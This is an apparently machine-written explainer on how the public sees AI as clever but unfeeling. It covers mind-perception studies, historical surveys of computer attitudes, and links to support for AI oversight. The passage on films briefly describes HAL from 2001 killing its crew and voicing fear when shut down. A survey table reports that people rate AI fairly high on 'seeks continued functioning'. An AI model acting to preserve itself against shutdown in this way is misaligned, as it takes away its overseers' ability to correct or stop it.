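# How the public pictures AI as intelligent but not human, and what that picture does to fear of AI and support for oversight

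## What does it mean to see AI as intelligent but not human?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as answering questions, recognising images or suggesting a diagnosis. Few users know how these systems work, but most have some idea of what sort of thing an AI is. A common picture is a mind that calculates, remembers and reasons better than a person but has no feelings, hunches or drives. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked thousands of Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". One person described a human brain that "operates without emotions", another a robot that "processes information but has no feelings", and another a genius friend with little emotional capacity.

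The picture of AI as intelligent but not human is what psychologists call a lay belief, an everyday theory held by people without expert knowledge of the subject. According to *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), people form such theories to work out what causes what, and get them from their own experience, other people and the media. The picture is also a mental model, a person's internal idea of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. Someone who pictures AI as a calculator will expect the same answer twice, while someone who pictures it as an office assistant will expect occasional mistakes. The picture also partly fits anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, because people who hold it grant AI a mind but leave out much of what a human mind contains.

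### Four claims in one picture

The picture bundles together four claims:

1. AI is more capable than people at mental work such as calculation, memory and reasoning.
2. AI does not feel anything.
3. AI does not judge by intuition.
4. AI wants nothing of its own.

A person can hold any of these without the others. Some of the Americans in the survey by Cheng and colleagues mentioned the Terminator, the killer robot from the films, which is clever and unemotional but has goals. One compared AI to a child that still has to learn but is happy and proud of what it produces. This AI has feelings but no superior ability. Another described AI as a computer that predicts the next word with "no understanding", which gives it neither. So if most people in a survey deny that AI has emotions, that doesn't show what they think about its judgement or goals.

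The claim about feeling concerns sentience, the capacity to have good or bad feelings, though researchers' definitions vary. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) defines sentience as the capacity to sense and feel, so the sentient machine in its experiments has sensors as well as moods. Sentience also differs from the ability to detect emotions, which a system might do well without feeling any. In *Patient perspectives on data sharing regarding implementing and using artificial intelligence*, an interview study about general practice, three of the patients worried that AI could not detect emotional states.

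Wanting also has two parts, instinct and autonomy. Instinct is an unlearned drive, such as the drive to survive. Autonomy is the capacity to set one's own goals and act without direction from others. A newborn has instincts but almost no autonomy, and a machine could conceivably have autonomy without instincts.

Two more terms concern what people do with their beliefs. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human over machine judgement even where the machine does at least as well. A patient who prefers a doctor because the software makes more mistakes is cautious rather than averse in this sense. Oversight means human control over AI, which can range from control of single decisions to limits on the technology as a whole. Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, asked German adults about software that would advise the doctors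 who guide ambulance crews from a distance, and respondents insisted that the doctor make every final decision. Pauketat and colleagues asked about global bans on advanced AI development. Someone could easily support one kind of oversight and oppose the other.

### What people may mean by intuition

Intuition, in the broad sense, is a judgement that comes quickly, without conscious steps the person could report. Its counterpart, deliberation, is slow, conscious, step-by-step reasoning. People use the word "intuition" more loosely in everyday talk, and those who say AI lacks it may mean any of several things.

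One is a gut feeling, the sense that a choice is right when the evidence does not settle it. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, Gerd Gigerenzer reports that executives at international companies described their choices as "gut decisions" when the data gave no clear answer.

Another kind of intuition is an expert's quick recognition. A doctor senses that something is wrong with a patient before being able to say what, and a chess master quickly sees a good move. Gigerenzer bases his definition of intuition on such cases. He calls it a feeling that rests on long practice, arrives quickly, and has grounds the person is unaware of. He describes an experiment in which skilled handball players watched a video of a match, named the option they thought best as soon as the picture froze, and then had extra time to study the frozen scene. Their first choice was usually better than the one they reached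 after reflection. Beginners in such tasks do better with more time, which fits the idea that this kind of intuition is learned.

People may also use "intuition" to mean common sense, the ordinary grasp of what is going on. One of the German respondents doubted that AI could put the whole situation in context the way a doctor can. Some people mean a moral sense. Philosophers have long used "intuition" for the direct perception of moral truths, as Gigerenzer notes, and lay people come close to this use. Asked where they would prefer an AI that reasons as humans do, one respondent quoted in *Position* (2026) named end-of-life care and criminal convictions, saying these decisions need more "emotion and morals".

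In the survey by Durdova and colleagues, respondents thought AI was better than people at spotting patterns but said it lacked intuition and "gut feeling", though it is unclear whether the same individuals held both views. According to Gigerenzer, an expert's gut feeling itself comes from cues learned through practice, so the two opinions seem to be in tension. Perhaps these respondents meant something other than expert recognition by "gut feeling", or perhaps they had never connected it with spotting patterns. A question that only asks whether AI "has intuition" cannot show which explanation is right.

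Instinct is different from intuition, although people often use the word as if it meant the same thing. In *Artificial intelligence in general practice in Germany*, a survey of family doctors, one doctor dismissed AI as a probability calculation "without instinct". He then asked about smell, skin colour and examination by touch, so he evidently meant clinical judgement and not a drive to survive. Intuition can help a chess master find a good move, but it doesn't make her want to win.

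### Agency and experience

Mind perception means attributing mental capacities to another being or thing. Most researchers divide these capacities into agency, which is the ability to plan, decide and act, and experience, which is the ability to sense and to feel things such as pain, fear or joy.

A baby has a lot of experience but hardly any agency, since it feels hunger but cannot plan a meal. A dog has plenty of experience and some agency, since it can learn to wait at a kerb. A pocket calculator has neither. Agency without experience is harder to find in nature, but *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* gives an example from religion. North Americans tend to rate God's mind as almost entirely agency, with no hunger, pain or embarrassment. The popular picture of AI is similar, and one American in the metaphor survey explicitly compared AI to a deity that has the data for grand decisions but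 lacks the empathy and morality that keep them fair.

The two dimensions, agency and experience, come from a survey by Gray and colleagues. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in that survey gave a robot moderate agency and almost no experience. The dimensions are useful, but they do not match the four claims exactly. "AI does not feel" is a claim about experience, so a rating of experience tests it directly. "AI is more capable" is only partly a claim about agency. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic without planning anything, so a person can rate an AI low on agency and still believe that it outperforms people. Drives belong to both dimensions, since hunger counts as experience and setting goals counts as agency, while intuition has no clear place in either.

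### How researchers find out what people believe

Rating scales are the most common method. Ladak and colleagues showed 975 Americans a selection from 26 entities, including ChatGPT, an ant and a rock, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how capable each was of feeling pain or pleasure, making plans and controlling itself. Because everyone answers the same questions, researchers can compare ratings of very different entities. Participants rated ChatGPT and the rock similarly on pain and pleasure, for example. But the researchers choose the wording, and people who have never wondered whether ChatGPT feels pain must still pick a number. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that answers about AI sentience often depend on how the question is framed.

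A badly chosen scale can also hide what people believe. The first study in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* used a nine-point scale from "feeling" to "reason". Someone who thinks people rely heavily on both has to mark the middle, and so does someone who thinks they rely on neither. The next study improved on this by using separate ratings for reason and feeling, but the analysis then subtracted one rating from the other. A respondent who gives AI 9 for reason and 3 for feeling therefore gets the same score as one who gives it 7 and 1, even though the first sees more feeling in AI.

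Open questions let people describe AI in their own words. Cheng and colleagues collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted them, first by software and then by hand, into 20 groups. The largest were a tool and a brain, with about 10 percent each, and a search engine, with 9 percent. Such answers are some evidence of what comes to mind first, but little evidence of what people would deny about AI. A person who writes "calculator" has not mentioned feelings, so the share of answers that mention missing feelings is not an estimate of how many people think AI has none. Scoring the answers can also introduce errors. The researchers measured how "warm" each metaphor was by how similar its wording was to lists of warm and cold words, and this method placed both "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" on the warm side. The metaphors themselves are probably safer evidence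 than the warmth scores.

In interviews and focus groups, researchers can ask people what they mean. A patient who says that AI lacks intuition may give an example that shows the worry is about empathy. Groups also bring out mixed views. In the six focus groups of *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, the 35 German patients saw AI as efficient and flawless but also impersonal. Such studies are too small to show how common a view is. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 of them and found that the interview studies averaged about 20 people each and that patients were under-represented. Much of the interview evidence on AI in diagnosis therefore reflects what clinicians think.

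None of these methods can show how a belief affects a person's other opinions, so researchers use vignette experiments. They randomly assign people to read different short descriptions, then ask everyone the same questions. Pauketat and colleagues invented an artificial assistant called Corion. In their first experiment, with 254 Americans, half read about a Corion that switches itself on when a cool breeze enters the room, stops its calculations and decides to read about wind. The other half read about a Corion that stays off until somebody turns it on. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the text.

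The method has its own weaknesses. Corion is fictional, and people may react differently to a paragraph about it than to a product they use every day. The experiment also does not show how many people already believe that AI is autonomous. The text may change more of readers' beliefs than the researchers intended. Readers of the autonomous version rated Corion's capacity to feel about 30 points higher out of 100, although the text described independence, not feelings.

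### Effect sizes and correlations

To say how large a difference is, researchers often use the effect size d: the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. Corion shows how it works. Readers of the autonomous version rated its autonomy at 74.74 on average, and readers of the other version at 11.58, a difference of 63.16 points. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average of its group. It was 21.34 in one group and 18.05 in the other, which combine to about 19.8 (square both, take the average, then take the square root). So

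d = 63.16 / 19.8 ≈ 3.2

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A d of 3.2 is very large, but here it shows only that people had read the text. The same text made them see AI in general as slightly more harmful (d = 0.28).

The effect in the German ambulance survey is about that size. On a scale from 1 to 4, men's average acceptance of the software was 3.02 and women's was 2.82, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in both groups, so d is about 0.34. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would be more accepting than a randomly chosen woman about 59% of the time. The averages differ, but knowing whether someone is a man or a woman barely helps in guessing what that person thinks.

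Calculating d by hand also helps check published figures. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* lists a d of 0.855 for the distance between its ratings of AI and the midpoint of the nine-point scale. The average was 8.35, the midpoint is 5 and the spread was 0.86, so d should be about 3.9. The paper lists the spread as d.

A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. It does not show that one causes the other, because the cause may run in the opposite direction or something else may influence both. In the German survey, people who used chatbots more often were more willing to accept AI in an ambulance call. Perhaps using chatbots makes people more accepting, or perhaps people who like technology do both. The gap between men and women illustrates how other factors can lie behind a link. It shrank by half, to 0.10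 points, once Durdova and colleagues accounted for age and how often people used various AI systems, and chance could explain the remaining gap.

In all four experiments with Corion, people who thought AI more harmful were also more likely to support bans on advanced AI, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. But in the three experiments that varied Corion's autonomy, the autonomous version raised perceived harm without detectably changing support for bans, so the correlations may not mean that fear produces the support.

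That probably doesn't refute the idea. If the whole correlation were causal, a rise of 0.28 in perceived harm should raise support by only about half as much, or 0.14. Support rose by 0.12 in the first experiment, which is impossible to distinguish from zero with 254 people. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 participants, support did not change, but the text had raised perceived harm by a d of only about 0.1, so the expected effect on support was tiny. A proper test would need a description that frightens people much more than Corion did.

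## Where did the picture come from, and why has it lasted?

Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, traces the question of whether a machine can think to René Descartes in the seventeenth century, long before the computer. Descartes thought a machine could pass for an animal but not for a person, because it couldn't hold a conversation or reason about something new. He believed reason separated people from machines, whereas in the popular picture of AI, machines reason well and people differ from them by having feelings. Most of the evidence on how this distinction changed comes from the decades after 1945.

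### The "giant brain"

The public learned about early electronic computers through newspapers. When the US Army presented ENIAC, a room-sized calculating machine, in February 1946, reporters called it a "giant brain". Edmund Berkeley titled his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. C. Dianne Martin studied the press coverage in *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993) and argued that such metaphors led readers to overestimate what computers could do. Scholars wrote about the subject too, and in *Thinking machines* (1966) the psychologist George Miller described an "enormous outpouring" of works on minds and machines over the previous decade or two.

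It is hard to establish how much of the public's picture came from the press. Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, wrote in *The social implications of information processing*, the December 1966 issue of the trade magazine Datamation, that few Americans had ever seen a computer. He said most knew of computers from newspaper stories and television events such as election broadcasts. The media are therefore the most likely source of the picture for most people, though wonder at fast arithmetic may also have contributed.

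Computer companies probably helped. Lee admitted that the industry's enthusiasm might have added to popular misconceptions. In the magazine that printed his article, an advertisement for a machine that reads typed pages boasted that it never phones in sick or comes back from the weekend with a hangover. The makers also claimed that it makes one error in a hundred thousand, compared with a human operator's one in a thousand. The advertisement was aimed at businesses, so few ordinary people would have seen it, but it already presented the machine as a worker that does mental work better than a person and has no human weaknesses.

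### What Americans thought in 1963

Lee's evidence was a May 1963 interview survey of 3,000 people chosen to represent the American public. Most saw the computer as an exciting and useful machine that helped business, science and the space programme. Many also believed that it could solve any problem and that its answers were always right. Some imagined a "superbrain" that thinks as humans do and acts independently of the people who run it. Hardly anyone understood how much depended on programmers.

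From these answers Lee identified two attitudes, which became known as the "beneficial tool" and "awesome thinking machine" views. Noble and O'Connor, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), summarise them as seeing the computer either as an instrument of human purposes or as a relatively autonomous entity. Lee called the two attitudes "completely independent" and said that unease could coexist with excitement in the same population. Knowing how useful someone thought computers were would therefore tell you little about how uneasy that person felt. In his article, Lee deliberately described his findings in words rather than numbers, so it does not show how many people were uneasy.

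Lee concluded that people were bothered most by the idea of a machine doing what they had thought only a human mind could do. It made them feel inferior and made human beings seem less special. Lee also looked closely at whether they were afraid of losing their jobs, and concluded that this was not the main worry.

This only partly matches the picture people have of AI today. People in 1963 already believed that the "superbrain" had superior mental ability. But they also believed it thought like a human, and those who feared it saw it as independent of human will, whereas many people now say that AI wants nothing of its own. Lee also reports nothing about the machine lacking feelings. He may not have asked, or perhaps people saw no need to mention it while they were still getting used to the idea that a machine could think.

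Lee also found that people who knew more about computers were less uneasy about them. Among college-educated people without technical training, those who encountered computers indirectly, through work or acquaintances, were less uneasy than those who did not. Unease was almost absent among people who used computers directly. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had seen something similar in about 60 users of a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who showed few signs of treating it as a person. Neisser concluded that the unease would pass. Lee was less sure, because he wondered how non-technical people would react to adaptive programs they could converse with. People who found computers disturbing may also have avoided them, which could help explain why users were less uneasy.

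### Can one person hold both attitudes?

Noble and O'Connor's own survey is another check on whether hope and unease are separate. In 1984 they gave users of an Australian university library 15 statements about computers, with wording drawn partly from Lee, and got 271 usable sets of answers. They then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. One group expressed enthusiasm and the other expressed distrust, for example that computers "have their own minds" and that they make serious mistakes because they ignore the human factor.

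Enthusiasm for computers was at most modestly opposed to distrust of them. The link between a statement and a group is called a loading, and on the distrust group, "computers will bring about a better way of life" had a loading of −0.32. Finding computers exciting had a loading of 0.05. Finding them so amazing that they "stagger your imagination" had one of 0.28, so amazement went slightly with distrust. If the enthusiasts and the distrustful were simply opposite camps, these loadings would be strongly negative. The loadings of single statements fit what Lee described, and they are better evidence here than the groups themselves, because the method keeps the two groups unrelated by design.

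The statement "These machines can make important decisions better than people" belonged about equally to both groups (0.33 for distrust and 0.32 for enthusiasm). Believing that a machine has better judgement than people can evidently make a person hopeful or worried. But the library users rejected this statement more firmly than any of the other 14, just ahead of the claim that computers have minds of their own. They could be impressed by a computer and still not want it to make important decisions.

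The questionnaire also shows how long the old image lasted. One of its statements still used the phrase "electronic brain machines" nearly forty years after ENIAC.

### From thinking machines to files and numbers

In the 1970s, surveys recorded more practical worries. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1971), a Social Survey Research Centre study for the Canadian government, was based on interviews with 1,030 people. Seventy percent agreed that computers would cause unemployment, 62 percent that computers make you think individuals are becoming numbers, and 55 percent that people would think less. About 60 percent saw the computer as an efficient mathematical machine, but only 16 percent saw it as an intelligent one.

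By then most Canadians knew computers through the mail. Only 13 percent said they had direct contact with a computer, but 72 percent received something at home that a computer had printed, usually a utility bill. Twenty-nine percent said their family had had trouble with computer errors in bills, subscriptions or credit. Among people with some contact, 65 percent agreed with the statement about becoming numbers, against 51 percent of those with none. Much of that gap arises because more people without contact had no opinion; 29 percent of both groups disagreed. Still, the result does not seem to fit Lee's finding that familiarity puts people at ease. People may learn something quite different about computers from getting a bill with an account number on it than from using one.

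The Canadian researchers also reported that people who feared computers accepted them less. The link was very strong and seems to contradict Lee. But they calculated the acceptance score from answers to a list of favourable and unfavourable statements, and the statements in their fear score appear to come from the same list. A person who agreed that computers threaten privacy would then gain a point for fear and lose points for acceptance, so some of the link comes from how the scores were calculated.

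Californians sounded more positive. In 1972, La Porte and Metlay had 980 adults interviewed at home for *They watch and wonder* (1973), and 64 percent said that automated factories had made life better. Two years later, they also asked about computers. In *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (1974), they report that 73 percent thought computers had made life better, about the same as for television, and under 15 percent thought they had made it worse. Of ten public problems, the privacy of personal records was the only one where more people expected more technology to hinder than to help, by 42 percent to 32.

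On jobs, 49 percent of the Californians thought more technology would help and 24 percent thought it would do harm, whereas 70 percent of the Canadians expected unemployment. The wording probably explains much of the difference. The Canadians were responding to a flat statement about computers, and people tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out. The Californians were asked about technology in general and chose between improvement, harm and no effect.

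In 1975 the magazine *Creative Computing* surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany. Ahl (1976), in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, concluded that people had become more optimistic about most uses of computers since a 1971 survey. The share of adults who agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number fell from 54 percent to 37 percent. But about a third of the 1975 respondents had training or practice with computers, far more than one would expect among the public of the time, so the drop may reflect who answered rather than a change in opinion.

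Lee had predicted that children who grew up with computers would not feel threatened by them. In the survey's full results from Creative Computing, only 54 percent of the 543 young people expected computers to improve health care, compared with 79 percent of the 300 adults. Young people were also less likely to call the computer a tool like a hammer or lathe (61 percent compared with 73) or to think it best suited to monotonous tasks (57 percent compared with 80). Ahl suggested that they imagined computers taking over some human decisions, and that this made them more fearful. If he was right, the idea of the computer as a thinking machine had persisted among young people.

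An Australian study gives only weak evidence that the worries grew. In 1983 Morrison published a repeat of Lee's study with students at the University of New England. Noble and O'Connor report that the most important group of answers was no longer the "beneficial tool" but a set of fears about lost jobs, dehumanisation, unreliable machines and their power over people's lives. "Most important" here means that this group accounted for the largest share of the differences between people's answers, and students could differ a great deal about the dangers of computers even if most were not very afraid. The students are also a poor match for the cross-section of Americans Lee surveyed twenty years earlier.

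The surveys can't quite establish that people stopped worrying about thinking machines and started worrying about jobs and records, because researchers had changed their questions too. La Porte and Metlay asked about computer data banks that would help administrators make decisions, and none of the statements in the Creative Computing survey was about whether computers think, so respondents had little chance to express that worry. The surveys do show that a new complaint, that computers treat people impersonally, had become familiar. When Zoltan and Chapanis surveyed accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore in 1982, one group of answers described computers as cold, impersonal and unforgiving. This comes close to saying that computers have no feelings, though people can also call a bank cold and impersonal.

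### Good at records, bad at counselling

The division of labour that people now associate with AI was already clear by the early 1980s. In *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, Wagman (1983) gave 121 students at the University of Illinois ten statements on each of ten areas of life. Each area is scored from 10 to 70, with low scores favourable to computers and 40 neutral.

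| Area | Average score |
|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 32.7 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 34.3 |
| Politics | 34.4 |
| Society | 35.6 |
| Finance and banking | 35.9 |
| Cognition | 42.7 |
| Values | 44.1 |
| Medicine | 45.7 |
| Education | 47.1 |
| Counselling | 51.8 |

These students' average score across all hundred statements was 404, where 400 is neutral, but they were favourable towards computers in some areas and unfavourable in others. The gap between mathematics and counselling was 17.5 points, which is very large (d ≈ 2.1). A single question about whether they liked computers would have suggested that they had no strong feelings.

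Computers were most welcome in criminal justice, but the statements Wagman quotes from this area are about storing information on criminals, keeping crime statistics and helping the police to catch suspects. None is about replacing a judge with a computer. The statements on counselling and medicine were about whether students would rather discuss a personal problem or their health with a computer or a professional. Students may therefore have been distinguishing between keeping records and dealing with a person, more than between one profession and another.

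Students who thought that the ability to reflect on one's own life separates people from computers also tended to be wary of computers as counsellors. Wagman suggested other reasons for the resistance: computers had a long history in mathematics but a very short one in medicine, and doctors and counsellors might feel that the machines threatened their pride in their own judgement. The history could explain part of the pattern, since people usually trust what they are used to. Professional pride is a less convincing explanation for this survey, because its respondents were students.

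### How the human side of the line moved

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, watched and interviewed children and adults who used computers. In *The Second Self* (1984) she described how they came to define human beings by feeling instead of reasoning. She argued that people work out what they are by comparing themselves with whatever seems closest to them. For a long time that was animals, so people thought the power to reason set them apart. Once they began comparing themselves with computers, reason seemed less special, and they looked to feelings such as love, fear and pain instead.

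Lee had hoped for almost the reverse. He expected people to develop a broader idea of the human being, one that included computers as an extension of the mind. The people Turkle listened to had stopped treating reason as the mark of being human and settled on something the machine did not have. Her account also helps to explain why the picture has lasted. If people define themselves by what machines lack, a cleverer machine does not refute the picture, because they just stop treating its new ability as distinctively human. But Turkle's evidence is what people told her, and it cannot show that computers caused the change.

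Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea by experiment in *The AI Effect* (2023). People who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than did people who had not. This supports part of Turkle's account, because the news about AI caused the difference. But the experiment was about what people value in human beings, and someone can decide that love matters more than calculation without becoming any surer that a machine can't love. The experiment also doesn't show that decades of news about computers have had the same effect, since a reaction to a short text could fade within days.

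### Films, chess and Go

Fiction gave people characters to associate with this picture, but few fit it exactly. HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), speaks calmly while it kills the crew, but says it is afraid when an astronaut shuts it down. The android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which began in 1987, thinks faster than his human colleagues and has no emotions for most of the series, yet he longs to be more human. Writers need characters who want something, so machines in stories nearly always have goals. Films may have taught people that a machine can be brilliant and cold, but they probably didn't teach people that it has no wishes.

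The chess match of May 1997 fitted the picture much better. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching around 200 million positions a second. To most people this must have looked like calculation defeating human insight. But one of the computer's moves in the second game seemed so human to Kasparov that he suspected a person had helped.

Go was harder to reconcile with the view that machines can only calculate. The game has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and strong players had long said they relied on intuition. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators but turned out to be excellent. Lee later said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculates probabilities, but that this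 move convinced him it was creative.

AlphaGo clearly made some people who understood Go doubt that machines lack intuition, whether or not such programs really have it. There is little sign that the wider public changed its mind. In the German ambulance survey by Durdova and colleagues, published ten years after the match, respondents still said that AI has no gut feeling. This is perhaps not surprising, because people who don't play Go could see that a computer had won again but not what was strange about the 37th move.

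## What kind of mind do people attribute to AI?

How people describe an AI's mind may depend on which machine they are picturing. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Eight percent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another 7 percent named images and videos, and 6 percent named generative AI or large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

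Fairly few Americans, therefore, think first of the robot from films. About half of the adults did not use chatbots, so some who named chatbots may know them only from the news or other people. Researchers have to ask directly about mental capacities to find out whether people believe these systems think or feel.

### Thirteen characters and two dimensions

The division of minds into agency and experience comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which analysed 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, an adult woman, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Respondents read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot that picked up social signals by sight and sound and responded with its gaze, face, posture and babbling.

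Each survey covered one capacity, such as feeling pain or remembering things. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters and marked which character in each pair was more capable of it. Gray and her colleagues surveyed 18 capacities this way, then used factor analysis to group capacities on which the characters ranked similarly. Eleven of them, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, formed a group they called experience. The other seven, including self-control, memory and planning, formed a group they called agency.

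According to Ladak and colleagues, respondents placed Kismet, a babbling robot, between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl in agency, which includes abilities like planning and remembering. They placed it about level with a dead woman in experience, the ability to feel.

The robot's low score for experience shows where it ranked relative to the other characters. People judged which characters had more of a capacity than others, and the researchers then scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 within this set. A score near the bottom could in principle mean "very little feeling" or "none", although the robot scored level with a dead person, which suggests something close to none.

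Kismet's moderate score for agency is harder to interpret. The fetus and a man in a persistent vegetative state also scored in the middle, but for experience, and the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) took this as a sign that people disagree about them. Kismet's score could reflect a similar disagreement between people who think a robot really plans and people who think it only carries out its program.

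The respondents' moral judgements also followed the two dimensions. The more agency they saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82 across the characters). The more experience they saw in it, the more painful they would find it to harm that character (0.85). If this holds for machines, people who see AI as clever and unfeeling should be more willing to blame it than to protect it.

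### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that the 2007 method shows how people rank beings, not how they think a mind is put together. If some people rank a dog above a robot for joy, and others rank the dog above the robot for pain, the analysis will group joy and pain together, even though no respondent considered whether the two are related.

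Weisman and her colleagues reversed the method by having each person judge a single character on 40 capacities. In the first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot. The researchers chose these two because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and the disagreements show which capacities go together. If those who think a robot can feel pride also tend to think it can feel guilt, people see the two capacities as related. The researchers repeated this study with 406 new participants, then had another 200 judge the beetle and the robot side by side. Finally, they had 431 people each judge one of 21 entities, ranging from a stapler to an adult human.

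All four studies produced three groups of capacities, which the researchers called body, heart and mind. Each group includes capacities from both of the older dimensions.

| Capacity | Gray and colleagues | Weisman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Experience | Body |
| Pain | Experience | Body |
| Desire | Experience | Body |
| Pride | Experience | Heart |
| Embarrassment | Experience | Heart |
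| Telling right from wrong | Agency | Heart |
| Self-restraint | Agency | Heart |
| Remembering | Agency | Mind |
| Working towards a goal | Agency | Mind |

Both results seem reliable. When Weisman and colleagues used the 2007 method, they found the same two dimensions. They suggest that people may use agency and experience to sort the beings in the world, and body, heart and mind to think about what goes on inside one of them. Both accounts separate bodily feeling from thinking, and *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a later study of how American adults think about children's minds, again found a sharp line between the two. The popular picture of AI puts it on the thinking side of that line.

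For AI, the three-part account is most useful for separating goals from desires. It groups working towards a goal with memory and sight, and having desires with hunger and pain. So a person can consistently believe that an AI pursues goals but wants nothing. A survey respondent who agrees that AI "has goals" may be thinking of a chess program trying to win, and may still deny that AI has any desires.

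The account also suggests that "agency" is a mixture of different abilities. Self-restraint and telling right from wrong belong with pride and guilt, so people who think a machine has no emotions may also rate it low on self-restraint and moral judgment, even if they think it plans well.

### How real AI systems score

Kismet was only one robot, and most respondents had probably never heard of it. In *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, Shank and Gott (2019) asked Americans in 2018 about AIs they had encountered themselves. Participants in one survey described an occasion when an AI seemed to plan, remember, control something or do something surprising. Those in the other described an occasion when an AI seemed to feel or want something, had human features or passed for a person. Both groups then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of 16 statements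 fitted the AI they had described. After the researchers removed unsuitable answers, 159 people remained in the first survey and 107 in the second.

| Statement about the AI | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Can plan actions | 3.29 | 3.42 |
| Can act to meet its goals | 3.21 | 3.62 |
| Can remember the past | 3.18 | 3.11 |
| Seeks continued functioning | 2.94 | 3.29 |
| Can reason | 2.65 | 3.04 |
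| Has desires | 1.68 | 2.29 |
| Can feel distress | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| Can experience emotional pain or pleasure | 1.48 | 1.92 |

These people had picked occasions when a machine seemed to have something like a mind, so their ratings are probably higher than the public's would be. They still rated the machines near the bottom of the scale for pain and pleasure. In the second survey, half of the people described an AI that someone had mistaken for a human, and their average rating for pain and pleasure was below 2.

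In the first survey, people rated AI surprisingly high on "seeks continued functioning," which sounds like a survival instinct. They scored it about as high as memory and more than a point above desires. Some may have been thinking of a device that returns to its charger or prompts for an update, while others may have thought that the machine tries to keep itself running. People are evidently less sure that AI wants nothing of its own than that it feels nothing, or at least their answers about what it wants depend more on the wording.

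In the widest comparison of AI systems, Ladak and colleagues asked participants to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, each shown with a short description and a picture. The AI systems' agency ratings ranged from 21.85 out of 100 for Jennie, a robot puppy made to keep people company, to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock got 4.01 and an adult human 93.72. Ratings for experience, the capacity to feel, were lower, ranging from 4.86 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for Jennie, which still scored far below an ant. ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock on experience, while a plate got 3.64 and an adult human 96.93.

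The low scores for experience match all the findings since 2007, but the scores for agency do not. In 2007, people rated a robot above a chimpanzee for agency. In the newer study, they rated every AI far below a chimpanzee and below an ant, with the highest-rated AIs level with a chicken. Ladak and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated eight AI systems, including the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, as having less agency than a frog.

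Differences in the questions probably explain part of this. The 2007 agency scores also covered memory, communication and recognising emotions, and the description of Kismet presented it as good at two of these. Ladak and colleagues asked only about planning and self-control, and the three-part account classes self-control under the heart, which people attribute to machines only slightly. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants' answers about planning and self-control were fairly closely correlated. Whatever the reason, "moderate agency" is a much less stable finding than "almost no experience".

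People can give an AI a low score for agency without thinking it is stupid. Participants read that AlphaZero, a later program from the makers of AlphaGo, plays chess and Go better than the best humans. They rated it among the highest of the AI systems for agency, but it still scored below 40.

Of the other things on the list, a corporation was most like the AI systems in having more agency than experience, though it scored higher than they did on both. The robot puppy hardly fitted this pattern, because its two scores were only 5 points apart. Chatbots fell in the middle of the AI systems for agency, and ChatGPT was near the bottom for experience. Even Replika, a companion chatbot whose description mentioned emotional support and empathy, scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT for experience. The average picture of AI has therefore probably not changed much now that more people think of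 chatbots than of robots when they hear "AI".

Participants were more willing to hold AI systems responsible than these scores suggest. They also rated how wrong it would be for each one to harm a person and how much blame it would deserve for a bad outcome. Tesla's self-driving car averaged 54.58, about the same as a chimpanzee, although its agency score was below 40. Ladak and colleagues think the seriousness of a road accident may have raised the score. Participants showed much less concern for the machines themselves. Jennie scored highest among the machines at 35.92, still below an ant. As the 2007 study would predict, machines received more blame than protection, but the blame seems to depend on more than the mind people attribute to them.

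### Do Americans see AI as warm?

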